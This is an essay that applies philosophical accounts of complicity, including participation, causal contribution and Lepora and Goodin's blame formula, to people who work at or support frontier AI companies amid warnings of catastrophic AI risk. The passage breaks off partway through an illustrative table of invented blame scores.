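# Complicity of researchers and employees in the collective imposition of AI risk

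## The charge of complicity and the problem of small contributions

To be complicit in a wrong is to be answerable for it because of one's part in what other people do. The idea is used by courts in judging getaway drivers and by philosophers in writing about soldiers. Critics of the AI industry, including some insiders, now apply it to the people who build the most capable AI systems. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Researchers had left with such warnings before, but this time two senior colleagues who stayed publicly agreed with him about the danger. One of them put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent (Nolan,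 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

If they are right, several thousand people go to work each day on something that may kill everyone else, and hardly any of them could stop it by staying at home. Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees, up from about 1,000 in November 2024, according to Sukheja's account of its stock-market filing in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*. Shareholders fund the work, and legislators permit it. Which of these people, if any, wrong the rest of us, and how badly? In a post that Outlook Business quoted in *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*, Coxon asked researchers at the AI companies whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Philosophers have argued for decades about whether that is a good excuse.

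### What the words mean

The accusation against AI companies is that they impose a risk of killing everyone. Imposing a risk means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A drunk driver who hits nobody has still imposed a risk on everyone he passed.

A drunk driver can impose a risk alone, but a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable general AI systems, needs the work of thousands of people. If what the company does is wrong, the wrong is collective, because many people commit it together and no single act would amount to it. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, takes genocide as his example. The wrongness of a genocide seems to differ from the combined wrongness of its murders, and Lawson finds it unclear how to blame the individual contributors when none of them is guilty of the genocide itself. The puzzle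 is harder at an AI company, because a genocide at least consists of murders. An engineer who fixes a bug in the code that feeds text to a model has done nothing that, taken alone, anyone would call even a small wrong.

The terms used to assign responsibility for a shared wrong come from criminal law. In English and American law, the principal is the person who commits the crime, and the accomplice is someone who intentionally helps or encourages the principal to commit it. As Bazargan-Forward (2017) explains in *Complicity*, complicity is a way of becoming liable for another person's crime, not a separate crime like conspiracy. A court that finds someone complicit treats her as though she had committed the crime herself. Her liability is derivative, meaning that it depends on the principal's, but she incurs it through her own acts. Under vicarious liability, by contrast, a commanding officer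 may be liable for what a subordinate did even if the officer did nothing wrong. So a charge of complicity against an AI company's staff has to rest on something they did to further the company's wrong, not merely on their employment there.

Lawyers disagree about what state of mind makes someone an accomplice. In an American case of 1938, Judge Learned Hand required that she act with the purpose that the crime succeed, while others think it enough that she knows her help will make the crime possible. By Hand's standard, it seems that almost no one at an AI company is an accomplice, since hardly anyone there wants a catastrophe. But this depends largely on how one describes the wrong. An engineer who does not intend anyone to die still intends the training run to succeed. If the wrong consists in carrying out such a run at all, given the risk, then she intends what her critics object to.

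A person can be an accomplice without the principal knowing about the help. Bazargan-Forward imagines a woman with a grudge against a bank who sees it being robbed and distracts an approaching patrol car. The law counts her as an accomplice even though the robbers never learn of her. A legislator therefore cannot escape the charge merely because he has never met an AI executive, although, unlike the woman, he may not want the executive's company to succeed.

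In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Pauer-Studer applies the terms "principal" and "accomplice" to morality, where an accomplice takes part in another's wrongful activity by encouraging or furthering it. She also reports the objection that an account limited to two individuals is too narrow, because people are often complicit with organisations. The principal, then, may be a person or a group, and an accomplice is anyone who takes part in or contributes to the principal's wrong without being its main author. By this definition, no one can be complicit in building frontier AI unless building it is wrong.

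### Accountability, blame and what to do next

People who ask whether a researcher is complicit are often asking three questions at once: whether she is accountable (open to justified demands for explanation, blame or repair), how much blame she deserves, and what she must do now.

The answers can differ a great deal for the same person, who may be clearly accountable for a harm, deserve much less blame than a murderer, and still have a lot to do in response. Christopher Kutz, a philosopher at Berkeley whose book *Complicity* (2000) is the starting point for much of the later literature, uses the example of the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of that book, he argues that everyone who intentionally took part in the raid meets a "threshold condition", which means that they are accountable in some form. He complains that moral philosophers have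 often stopped there. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about a talk he gave on the book, gives one opinion on what follows from being accountable. It does not accuse any individual crewman of homicide, but it argues that the crewmen have a permanent moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa lacks, and that this connection calls for regret, memory, confession and perhaps active support for peace with post-war Germany.

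Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, asks how morality can give each of us a reason to act in a way that would prevent a future harm if enough of us did it. She warns that philosophers conflate this with a different problem. The warning matters for AI because the catastrophe, unlike the bombing of Dresden, has not happened, and whether someone deserves blame for past work doesn't settle what they should do now. An engineer who joined a company years ago in honest ignorance of the danger may deserve no blame for those years and still be obliged to leave. Another may deserve considerable blame for what she built and yet be obliged to stay, because nobody else knows how to make it safe.

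*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combines several questions about responsibility in a single rating. It asked 272 experts to rate, from one to five, how responsible various actors were for addressing each of a range of AI risks. The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI the highest ratings. Governments, regulators and standards bodies received medians of four to five for most kinds of risk, and users and affected people got a "moderate" rating at best. But the survey defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a five might mean that an actor helped to cause the risk or that it was well placed to reduce it. The actors were also types of organisation and affected group, and there is no obvious way to divide a developer's rating among 5,300 employees.

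### Two everyday principles

Kutz's difficulty starts from two assumptions that most of us grow up with. Pauer-Studer gives them as the Individual Difference Principle and the Control Principle:

- I am accountable for a harm only if something I did made a difference to whether it occurred.
- I am accountable for a harm only if I could control whether it occurred, by producing it or preventing it.

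The difference principle and the control principle both protect people from unfair blame. The difference principle excuses a child who was out in the garden when a vase fell, because she made no difference to its fall. The control principle excuses a driver whose brakes fail without warning, because he had no control over hitting the pedestrian, although he did make a difference to what happened. Kutz's full statement of the difference principle also makes a person answerable only for the difference her own act made, and not for what others did.

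The Dresden raid shows what follows from the two principles. According to the post about Kutz's talk, about 1,000 aircraft took part, with 8,000 crewmen aboard and many thousands more people in planning and support, and the raid probably killed 35,000 civilians. Had 999 aircraft flown, just as many people would have died. So each crewman can truthfully say that he made no difference. He can add that he had no control, since the city would have burned without him. The same is true of every other man on the raid, and the group consists only of these men. Kutz concludes in *Moral Accountability and Collective Action* (2000), another chapter of the book, that if individuals answer only for the effects they produce, and no individual makes a difference, then no one is accountable for what we do together.

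Suppose a harm occurs whenever at least *k* people contribute, and *n* people do. If *n* = *k*, every contributor is pivotal, meaning that the outcome would have changed without their act, so under the difference principle each of them is open to blame. If one more person joins, so that *n* = *k* + 1, the harm would still occur if any one contributor withdrew. Nobody is then pivotal, and under the difference principle, nobody is open to blame. By this reasoning, an air force could clear all its crews of blame by sending one more aircraft than the job required. Few people will accept that conclusion, yet it follows directly from a principle that most of them use every day.

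This is the no-difference problem, in which each contributor can truly say that the outcome would have been the same without them. It can arise without war or military orders. Bazargan-Forward describes a villain who collects money from criminals to have a political figure murdered. Hundreds of small donations bring in far more than the hitman costs. Any one donor's money may go unused, but Bazargan-Forward still counts that donor as liable for the murder.

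The problem can also arise without any surplus, when each contribution is too small to notice. Nefsky borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart that will carry it to ten thousand men suffering from thirst in the desert. One pint, shared equally, gives each man about a drop, too little for him to feel any less thirsty, but all the pints together would end the suffering. Here the contributions do good, and each person could use the no-difference problem as an excuse to keep their water.

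Writers on technology often mention a related issue, the "problem of many hands". *AI's moral architects*, a Maastricht University article about a researcher in AI ethics, describes it as the difficulty of assigning blame when many people contribute to an outcome, as hundreds of practitioners may to a single AI product. The researcher denies that this absolves the individual developer. *Excuses, excuses*, a paper on the professional identity of AI developers, makes the related argument that the industry leaves them free not to think about their own responsibilities, and that nothing justifies this. Much of the problem of many hands comes from not knowing who did what, so better records might do much to solve it, but they would not help with the no-difference problem. Even with a complete list of who flew in which aircraft at Dresden and what each of them dropped, every man on the list could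 still say that the city would have burned without him.

Companies can make the same excuse as employees. Samuel Marks, the other of the two Anthropic researchers who backed Coxon, wrote that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. An engineer can say that her company would carry on without her, and the company can say that its rivals would carry on without it. The company usually also claims that the world is better off with a careful developer in front, though *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) reports that one of its former researchers came to doubt this. But the argument that rivals would carry on anyway is the crewman's excuse, and if it clears both employees and companies, nobody is responsible for the risk.

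### Four people and four views

Four hypothetical people illustrate the dispute. Nora is a pretraining engineer at a frontier AI company. She does capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, on a team of forty that would finish the next model without her. Piet is an alignment researcher at the same company. He does safety work, which is meant to make the systems less dangerous. Gwen owns a few thousand dollars' worth of the company's shares, which she bought from another investor, so none of her money went to the company. Walter is a legislator who voted against a bill that would have required safety tests before a company could release a new model. The bill failed by twelve votes and would have failed by ten if he had voted for it.

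Nora, Gwen and Walter can all appeal to both everyday principles. Piet's position is odder because his research, if it works, does make a difference, by reducing the risk. But he may also make the company's products easier to sell or improve a dangerous project's reputation, and he could then increase the risk overall.

They also differ in how directly they are involved in the wrong, if it is one. Kutz distinguishes harms that people do by acting jointly, harms that one person facilitates without intending to promote them, and harms that result from the unconcerted acts of many, such as environmental damage. Nora and Piet act jointly with their colleagues. Walter seems closer to a facilitator, and Gwen's case is hard to classify, so a theory that works for Nora may fail for Gwen or Walter. Rival companies in a race do not act in concert, though together they may produce a risk that none of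 them would have chosen. Voting and buying raise the no-difference problem as much as bombing does, and *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* discusses both whether an individual must vote and whether it is wrong to buy products that others made in objectionable ways.

There are four competing responses to the two principles. Kutz holds that taking part is enough, so Nora is accountable for what her company does because she intends to do her part in it, regardless of how much difference she makes. A second group of philosophers holds that an accomplice must contribute causally to the wrong, though some of them add that an act can be among the causes of a harm that would have happened anyway. A third group counts only the difference a person makes, and judges Nora by how much better or worse things go, or can be expected to go, because she took the job. A fourth group places work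 on such systems under a deontological bar, a rule against a kind of act that holds even when breaking it would do more good. They think Nora should refuse the job even if her being there made everyone a little safer.

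## The view that taking part is enough

Kutz first asks what makes an act joint, and then who is responsible for it. Lawson explains that Kutz deliberately keeps his account of joint action minimal. Two other accounts require more. For the philosopher Michael Bratman, people share an intention only if each knows that the others have it and has it partly for that reason. Margaret Gilbert uses the example of two people walking together, who match their pace, watch for hints that the other would like to turn, and take turns fighting off the brambles. Kutz agrees that some joint acts involve this kind of mutual awareness, but a theory that required it of all joint acts would excuse too many people, including employees who say they are just doing their job and members of crime syndicates, whose bosses deliberately keep their roles apart.

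He requires only a participatory intention, which is the intention to do my part in something a group does. My part is whatever task I ought to do if we are to reach a goal we share. Suppose you and I plan a picnic, and you buy the wine while I buy the cheese. My intentions explain my trip to the shop in the ordinary way, but they refer to our having a picnic, which I cannot do alone.

A group acts jointly when its members act on such intentions and their ideas of the goal overlap. For Kutz, these ideas overlap when at least one situation would satisfy all of them. If you picture a picnic by the river and I picture one anywhere outdoors, our ideas overlap because a picnic by the river would satisfy both. We can act jointly even if neither of us wants the picnic very much.

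Suppose we have a picnic and I alone buy the cheese. Kutz calls me the exclusive author of that purchase. Each of us is an inclusive author of the picnic, because each of us can say "we had a picnic". Pauer-Studer explains that I am the author of the purchase because I caused it, and an author of the picnic because I bought the cheese for it.

### The Complicity Principle

Kutz's Complicity Principle has two halves, which he calls the basis and the object of accountability:

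- Basis: I am accountable for what other people do if I intentionally participate in their wrong, or in the harm they cause.
- Object: What I am accountable for is the wrong or harm that we do together, whatever difference I actually make.

A navigator on one of the thousand aircraft over Dresden plots a course that makes sense only as part of a raid, and he means it to be part of one. The other crewmen have similar intentions, and burning the city would fulfill them all. By the first half of the principle, he must therefore answer for what the others do as well as for what he does. By the second half, he must answer for the whole firestorm, not just one eight-thousandth of it or the few bombs his own aircraft dropped. This reasoning doesn't depend on the number of aircraft, so the crews are still responsible if the air force sends more aircraft than it needs. A crewman whose bombs jam has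 also taken part in the raid.

Kutz gives intention so much weight because he thinks a group's acts represent its members' own conception of what they are doing. The navigator has made the raid his project, so when another crew drops its bombs, it carries out what he also set out to do, and he cannot treat the result as something that merely happened near him.

Lawson supports the principle with a smaller case, in which A, B and C conspire to kill D, and each stabs him once and runs away. In one version, any two of the wounds would have killed D, so no single wound was necessary or sufficient. We could charge each attacker with assault or attempted murder, but neither charge accounts for D's death. In another version, each wound alone would have killed D, so each attacker can say that the other two killed him and that he himself only damaged a corpse. Hardly anyone would conclude that nobody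 murdered D. According to the Complicity Principle, each attacker must answer for the murder because each was trying to help kill D.

The principle treats participants differently from direct killers. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* defends Kutz's book against a reviewer by arguing that Kutz accepts that a person who directly causes a harm owes something special for it, and that complicity is a further layer of responsibility. What a participant owes also depends on who is asking. For example, a survivor of Dresden may ask things of the navigator that a historian may not. Kutz criticises moral philosophers for ignoring how responses to a wrong vary with the positions of agents, victims and onlookers.

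### Which group is the wrongdoer?

This reasoning applies only where people act jointly. Kutz deals separately with facilitators, such as a shopkeeper who sells a crowbar to a man she suspects of burglary, and with harms like pollution. Motorists together heat the planet, but none drives in order to do his part in heating it. Kutz denies that they are "intentional participants in a collective act of pollution".

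The staff of one AI company clearly act jointly. Nora, the pretraining engineer, and her colleagues work on the same model and share the goal of completing it. Catastrophe is not their goal, but the principle covers harm that people cause by acting together as well as wrongs they set out to do. Unlike the motorists, Nora and her colleagues perform a joint act, the training run, from which the harm would follow.

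It is much less clear that rival companies act jointly. Suppose Nora wants her company to be the first to build a system more capable than any human, and an engineer at a rival wants his company to be first. They cannot both get what they want, so their intentions do not overlap. Some researchers may really want somebody to build such a system and be content to see a rival succeed. Those researchers may share a project even if they work for different companies. But competitors do not share a project just because one can describe both as wanting somebody to build the system. In the same broad sense, two shoppers reaching for the last loaf are both trying to get somebody to buy it, but they are not buying it together.

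The word "race" obscures the difference. Runners in a foot race act jointly because, although each wants to win, they all intend to do their part in holding a race over an agreed course and under agreed rules. Competition without that agreement is closer to traffic on the Washington Beltway, one of the hard cases in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*. According to the post, everyone there drives too fast, and at least one person a day dies as a result. Yet the average driver doesn't make the road more dangerous by being on it, and would make it slightly more dangerous by slowing down. The post leaves open whether someone who drives to work at 70 miles an hour is complicit in the deaths. AI companies argue much as this driver might when they warn that a careful developer who dropped back would leave the lead to worse ones.

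If the race is not a joint act, Nora does not have to answer for what rival companies do, and the Complicity Principle does not make her one of the authors of a catastrophe caused by a rival's system. But she still has to answer for what her own company does. Lawson assumes that one motorist's emissions do no harm, so without a joint act there is little to accuse the motorist of. A frontier AI company, however, may expose everyone to a serious risk by itself. If that is wrong, the wrong has a definite group of authors whether or not other companies are racing.

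Under Kutz's principle, however, the company can again excuse itself by pointing to rivals who are not its partners. The crewmen could not excuse themselves by saying that others would have burned the city without them, because those others were their partners. If two companies independently built systems that were each bad enough to kill everyone, each could say that the other would have done it anyway, and we would need an argument other than Kutz's to answer them.

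On Kutz's view, employees cannot shift the blame to their company, because a group cannot literally be guilty. In a passage that Soyo_Kim (2025) reproduces in notes on collective guilt, he argues that only a group's members can feel shame, guilt or regret, and that holding someone accountable works partly through such feelings. Another set of notes by Soyo_Kim includes Kutz's complaint that the law of conspiracy treats a joint intention as a thing in itself, when it is only an overlap among individuals' intentions. On this view, once we know whose intentions overlap, and on what, there is no further fact about which group is the wrongdoer. These groups need not match companies. Two companies that agreed to train a model together would form one group, while a company's frontier team and the team that maintains its old translation software might form two.

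### The engineer, the reluctant employee and the cook

Kutz tests his theory on a company that sells land mines. One of its engineers designs control modules, which he has reason to believe go into mines as well as ordinary consumer products. He need not intend the sale of the mines, let alone the civilian deaths, and he can identify with his work if it is described as helping to produce whatever the company sells. Kutz still holds him accountable, because he keeps working with the company towards its ends.

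The engineer makes a component with innocent uses and can forget about the mines for weeks, whereas Nora works directly on the system that critics object to. She cannot deny her involvement, so she has to argue that the training run is acceptable. But mines kill people when they work as intended, while an AI catastrophe would presumably be a failure from the company's point of view. The charge against Nora therefore depends more on showing that it is wrong to take the risk. If it is, then by Kutz's principle she takes part in that wrong, even if her team would have finished the model without her.

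An employee can dislike a project's goal and still intend to contribute to it. Kutz discusses Miriam, a university researcher with pacifist leanings. The Defense Department funds her research on a technology that will probably go into weapons. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her activities are "functionally intelligible", meaning that we can make sense of them, only if she intends to serve the larger project. The same goes for an engineer who thinks his company should never build its next model but tunes the training code for the salary. His dislike may be sincere, but when the code fails he fixes it. He is still trying to make the training run succeed, which is all that a participatory intention requires.

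It is harder to say whether a cook in the company canteen takes part. Engineers need to eat, so in a sense she does something the group needs. But she would cook the same lunch at a bank, and we can explain everything she does without mentioning AI. By the test that makes Miriam a participant, the cook seems to be at most a facilitator. Kutz, however, counts the land-mine company's shipping clerk as a participant, though a peripheral one, and the clerk could presumably pack toys in the same way. The difference may be that shipping the mines is a step in selling them, whereas cooking lunch is not a step in training a model.

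However, the theory has an odd consequence for cooks. Suppose a second cook took the job because she believes in the company's mission and sees her lunches as a contribution to it. She seems to have a participatory intention that the first cook lacks, although their lunches are identical. Kutz could reply that we do think differently of people who enthusiastically support a bad cause. That is true, but one may doubt that enthusiasm alone should decide whether making lunch is complicity.

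### Whether an employee can disown the goal

Pauer-Studer thinks that Kutz's reply to Miriam relies too much on psychology. Kutz says that Miriam's view of her job is "not plausibly sustainable psychologically", but some people sustain such views without difficulty. Kutz wants his conclusion to hold however well someone deceives herself, and a claim about what people can bear to believe cannot guarantee that. Pauer-Studer also objects that Kutz takes his notion of intelligibility from functionalism, the theory that defines a mental state by its causes and effects, although Kutz had meant to link the participant to the group by purpose rather than by cause.

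She proposes looking at the standards that define a role. A basketball player can break the rules occasionally, but if he rejects them altogether, he is no longer a basketball player. Similarly, a judge's work has to aim at justice. Someone working for an institution that makes a role's defining standard impossible to meet cannot coherently claim that role, so he cannot use it to clear himself of complicity.

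Pauer-Studer's example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS's own court system. From 1943 he investigated corruption and unauthorised killings in the concentration camps. He arrested the head of the Gestapo at Auschwitz for 2,000 murders and persuaded an SS court to issue a warrant against Adolf Eichmann for misappropriating diamonds. She argues that Morgen had "anything but participatory intentions" for the crimes of the SS. Yet the trial his work led to served Himmler, who allowed it in order to deter camp commandants from corruption. Morgen described himself as an ordinary judge upholding the law, but he told his interrogators that Hitler was the supreme judge in that state. She finds him complicit because he could give no coherent account of his work that separated it from the SS.

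Kutz can reasonably answer both parts of this. Morgen may not have intended the crimes, but he intended to do his part in running the SS courts, just as the engineer intends to do his part in making the company's products without intending anyone's death. Kutz can also treat intelligibility as a question about the work rather than the worker's peace of mind. The question is then what goal best explains why Miriam does these things in this order, and self-deception doesn't affect the answer.

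Pauer-Studer's own account also depends on what people claim to be. It works well against an engineer who calls himself a guardian of the public at a company that makes guarding the public impossible, but less well against one who says he writes code for money, since his company does nothing to undermine that description. However, she improves on the simplest version of the participation view by refusing to count everyone in an organisation as complicit merely because of their professional role, since a person may stay to subvert the organisation. She adds that the integrity of those who stay may still be open to question.

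### From the chief executive to the clerk

If every participant answers for the whole wrong, then a chief executive and a shipping clerk seem to answer for the same thing. The philosopher Tracy Isaacs raises this objection, and Lawson supports it by drawing on Larry May, who has written on crimes against humanity. For May, a leader epitomises the intent of the state, and we presume that he intends what its members are allowed to do, but we don't presume this of a private. Gilbert puts the difficulty as a dilemma about Dresden. The principle is very hard to believe if it means that we may blame any one bomber for the destruction of the city, and true but uninformative if it means only that onlookers may reproach him. On the first reading, every employee of a large AI company would be to blame for endangering all of humanity.

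Kutz does distinguish the roles. Executives have what he calls executive intentions, which aim at the whole outcome and direct other people's work, while the engineer and the clerk have subsidiary intentions, which aim at part of that outcome. Lawson argues that a person is more responsible the more her job forces her to treat the group's goal as if it were worth pursuing for its own sake. The vice-president in charge of selling mines may care only about her bonus, but she has to pursue sales, choose her actions to promote them and check whether they are rising. The engineer has to make sure the mines work, and the clerk only has to get packages to the right address.

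The number of hours worked hardly matters on this account. The vice-president is more responsible than the clerk, even if she comes in only now and then and the clerk works twelve-hour shifts. How much someone causally contributes matters only after we have settled what kind of role they play. Lawson admits that this doesn't give a clear numerical value, but it puts the people at an AI company in a plausible order. Those who decide what the next model should be able to do come first, then engineers like Nora, and people who run the payroll come a long way behind. The reply answers May's point about leaders fairly well. It answers Gilbert less well, because Nora is still to blame for the whole, even if her share of that blame may now be smaller.

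Isaacs and Gilbert also object that Kutz puts too much weight on the will. Isaacs writes that nobody can be responsible for taking part in a collective action that does not take place. No AI catastrophe has taken place, but the training runs have. If exposing people to the risk is itself a wrong, then that wrong has already happened and Nora has taken part in it. She would be accountable for the catastrophe only if it came about. Lawson adds that the same is true of individual action. Someone who wakes up intending a murder, then hits his head and forgets the plan, has not murdered anyone, but nobody takes this as a reason to ignore intentions when a murder does occur.

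### Lawson's wider principle

Lawson thinks Kutz lets the motorists off too easily. He would replace intentional participation with knowing contribution, so that a person who knowingly contributes to a harmful outcome of combined acts is accountable for the whole outcome, as in Kutz's account. The contributors need not share a goal. He argues that a person's responsibility should depend on how she ought to understand her actions, and that a motorist who knows about climate change ought to see her driving as part of it.

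On this view, unlike Kutz's, engineers at rival AI companies could be jointly accountable for the danger that the race creates, even if each wants the others to lose. The canteen cook would probably be accountable too, and so might the electricity company's staff and anyone who pays for a subscription. Lawson answers the charge that he asks too much by saying that such people are only very slightly to blame and that a modest excuse will do. A clerk with a family to support and few other jobs open to him is almost certainly justified in staying. A pretraining engineer, with a bigger role and probably better prospects elsewhere, would need a stronger excuse.

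The word "knowingly" is harder to apply. Lawson's motorists know roughly what emissions do, but people at an AI company know at most that its work might end in catastrophe. We would have to change the principle to cover people who knowingly add to a risk, and then a worried engineer would be accountable while a colleague who sincerely thinks the danger is imaginary would not. Lawson sees merit in including people who ought to know better, but he leaves them out because including them would raise hard questions about how far people must educate themselves.

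It is also unclear what "contribute" means. Kutz could identify contributors by their intentions. Lawson drops the shared goal, says that the actual difference a person makes is irrelevant, and holds that a single car does no harm. It is then hard to see why driving counts as a contribution to climate change but complaining about the weather does not. The natural answer is that exhaust fumes are among the causes of warming, but this brings back the causal condition that Lawson and Kutz wanted to avoid.

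### A morality we make together

Kutz (2000) argues that Kantian ethics, like consequentialism, has trouble explaining complicity. *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms* (Williams, 2018) uses Kant to explain the cases Kutz finds hardest, with climate change as its main example. Williams argues that complicity lies in moral support, which people give to a way of living together by taking part in it, regardless of what they intend or how much difference they make.

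Williams starts from Kant's claim that one must tell the truth even to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. He relies on Tamar Schapiro's reply that honesty is a rule for people who deal with each other in good faith. When the murderer abandons good faith, the rule loses its point, and obeying it makes one complicit. Williams extends this to institutions. In a decent organisation, doing one's job upholds an arrangement that gives people fair rewards and serves a worthwhile purpose. If others betray that purpose, the same conscientious work may become an endorsement of something bad. Nora could therefore have become complicit without changing how she works, because the company around her had changed.

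Williams argues that sometimes no innocent choice is left. One of his examples, from Lucy Allais, is a rich person approached by a beggar in a state that fails to guarantee the poor a living. She may leave him to ruin if she refuses, but even if she gives, he still lacks what he has a right to, a living that does not depend on anyone's kindness. Another example, from Christine Korsgaard, fits rival AI companies better. In Kant's state of nature, each person has a right to defend himself but can only use his own judgement about when he is in danger, so even well-meaning people end up using force on one another. They have a duty to set up a public authority, but none of them can fulfil it alone. Similarly, if no authority over all the AI companies settles how much risk is acceptable, a company that goes ahead imposes its own judgement on everyone, and one that holds back is subject to its rivals'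 judgement. The race could therefore implicate all of them without being a joint act.

One objection is that a charge of complicity may carry little weight if it applies to everyone. Williams cites Hannah Arendt's remark that where all are guilty, no one is, and he concedes that talk of universal complicity can turn into hand-wringing or protect the people most responsible. He replies that people differ in how much power they have and how much support they give, and that his account permits sharper accusations against some of them. Another objection is that nobody can be to blame for what they cannot avoid. Williams answers that he is not exactly talking about blame. He uses "complicity" to mean a charge that we bring against ourselves, and he regards accepting it as a first step towards withdrawing our support.

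That answer fits the citizens of a country that runs on fossil fuels, most of whom cannot opt out. It fits Nora much less well, because she can resign. Williams allows that people can opt out of some collective harms, such as factory farming, and a job at an AI company is more like buying factory-farmed meat than like living in an industrial economy. If Nora leaves, she will still live in a society that allows the race to continue, and by Williams's account she, like the cook and everyone else, will still lend it some support.

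## The view that an accomplice must contribute causally

On a causal view, Nora can end her complicity by resigning, at least for models she has not yet worked on. She could not do so if living in a society that tolerates a wrong were enough to support it. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, hold that a person is complicit only if she does something that contributes, or might contribute, to someone else's wrong. Lepora is a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and many of the book's cases come from aid work in war zones, where people who want to help the victims often have to deal with those who harm them. After the Rwandan genocide, aid agencies in the refugee camps worked through the militias that had carried it out.

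Lepora and Goodin set three minimum conditions for being complicit:

- The person's contribution is neither involuntary nor accidental.
- She knows that she is contributing, or is culpably ignorant of it.
- She knows that what she is contributing to is wrong, or is culpably ignorant of that.

An accomplice need not share the wrongdoer's aim. In one of the book's examples, which Soyo_Kim reproduces in notes, a wife wants drugs to keep her husband asleep while she sees her lover, and a doctor prescribes them for a huge fee. The doctor would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay for another, yet he is clearly complicit in wronging the husband. An engineer who works only for his salary and doesn't care whether the model is ever finished is in much the same position.

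Lepora and Goodin think Kutz conflates participating in a project with contributing to it from the outside. Someone who gives a Boy Scout money at the door has contributed to the troop's project without joining the troop. Kutz had to find a participatory intention in everyone he wanted to hold accountable, however reluctant they were. A causal view requires only a knowing contribution, so it can also cover suppliers and lenders who never join in.

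### Accomplices, co-principals and bystanders

Lepora and Goodin use "complicity" more narrowly than most people do. In their account, people who carry out a wrong together are co-principals rather than accomplices, because their acts are part of the wrong itself. According to their précis of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), each co-principal bears full responsibility for the wrong. They also exclude people whose involvement has no causal effect, such as someone who pardons a wrong that is wholly in the past. Such people may deserve criticism, but not as accomplices.

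The same behaviour can fall on either side of the lower boundary. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book with examples from technology, considers a person who fails to report a crime. If the criminals commit another crime because they know he will keep quiet, his silence contributes to it.

The upper boundary matters more for Nora. According to the summary, a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm is a contributor to the harm that others later do with it, but consultants who customise and install a database for a regime to track innocent people are co-principals. Nora falls somewhere between them. She helps to build the system that critics object to, rather than just publishing an improvement for others to use, but she doesn't decide what happens to it.

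Lepora and Goodin's examples also leave it unclear whether Nora is a co-principal or an accomplice. They say that the Dresden pilots' acts together constituted the firebombing, which makes the pilots look like co-principals. Yet they describe two scientists as complicit in producing a nuclear bomb, one who helps to plan it and one who does a technical job for pay. Nora seems more like a pilot if the wrong is the training run itself, and more like the paid scientist if it is the company's decision to expose the public to the finished system. This matters because a co-principal is responsible for the whole wrong, however much she contributed.

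### Four factors

Suppose the company is the principal and Nora is its accomplice. According to Lepora and Goodin, how much blame she deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible she is for her own act, how much she contributed, and how far she shares the company's purpose.

How bad a wrong is is separate from how much the wrongdoer is to blame. Suppose Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots another woman, and Jim shoots the other woman. Jim has done the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. Lepora and Goodin argue that the law is mistaken when it ties the accomplice's blame to the principal's blame rather than to the wrong itself. An AI company's directors might deserve little blame because they honestly misunderstood the danger, while a researcher who fully understood it deserved much more.

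For Lepora and Goodin, a contributor's responsibility depends on whether she acted voluntarily, whether she knew that she was contributing, and whether she knew that what she contributed to was wrong. If any of these is entirely missing, she deserves no blame. She meets the knowledge conditions if she could and should have known, which means that the information was available and worth her time to find. Unlike Lawson, they therefore include people who did not know but should have. For AI it is hard to say who those people are, since experts disagree about whether the work is dangerous at all.

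The contribution factor has the most parts. The main one is centrality, which measures how often the wrong would depend on her act. Lepora and Goodin imagine listing the ways in which the wrong might come about and weighting each by its probability. An act's centrality is the share of the total weight that belongs to the ways in which the act is necessary:

centrality = (probability of the ways in which the act is necessary) ÷ (probability of all the ways)

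One of Lepora and Goodin's examples is a firing squad of four marksmen whose bullets strike at the same moment. Suppose that any one bullet would kill, and that each gun independently jams one time in ten. A marksman's shot is necessary only when his gun works and the other three jam, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1³, or 0.0009. The victim is almost certain to die, so the marksman's centrality is also about 0.0009. This is not zero, and they call such an act "potentially essential".

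Proximity means an act's place in the causal chain, not physical distance. The more choices and accidents lie between an act and the wrong, the less certain the act is to lead to it, and the less responsible the person is. Pretraining comes early in the chain, before further training, safety tests and the decision to release the model, and someone could halt the work at any of these stages. But an early act can count for more if nobody can reverse it. For example, a company cannot recall a model that it has published for anyone to download, though it can delete one that it has only trained.

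Lepora and Goodin also ask whether the person helped make the plan or merely followed it, and how she responds to what others are doing. Someone who has adopted a plan tries to make it work, while someone who only accepts it does exactly what it requires, even when she can see that this will defeat its purpose. Timing matters too, because condoning a wrong afterwards may help keep the practice going.

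Finally, purposes can differ in how much they overlap, how strong they are, and how much they guide what a person does. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, use the same lists to assess doctors at fertility clinics that promote unproven treatments. They argue that a doctor need not share the clinic's commercial aims to be complicit, since the clinic can't provide most of these treatments without doctors.

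### Scoring the engineer and the alignment researcher

Lepora and Goodin call blame a function of the four factors, and *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* writes the function out:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

This fits two claims in the formula for blame. A person with no responsibility deserves no blame, because responsibility multiplies both terms. A person can also deserve blame without sharing the wrongdoer's aim, because the formula adds shared purpose rather than multiplying by it.

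The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1. They compare Nora with Piet, the alignment researcher, assuming that the company's wrong is as bad as a wrong can be.

| | Responsibility | Badness | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.27 + 0.18 = 0.45 |
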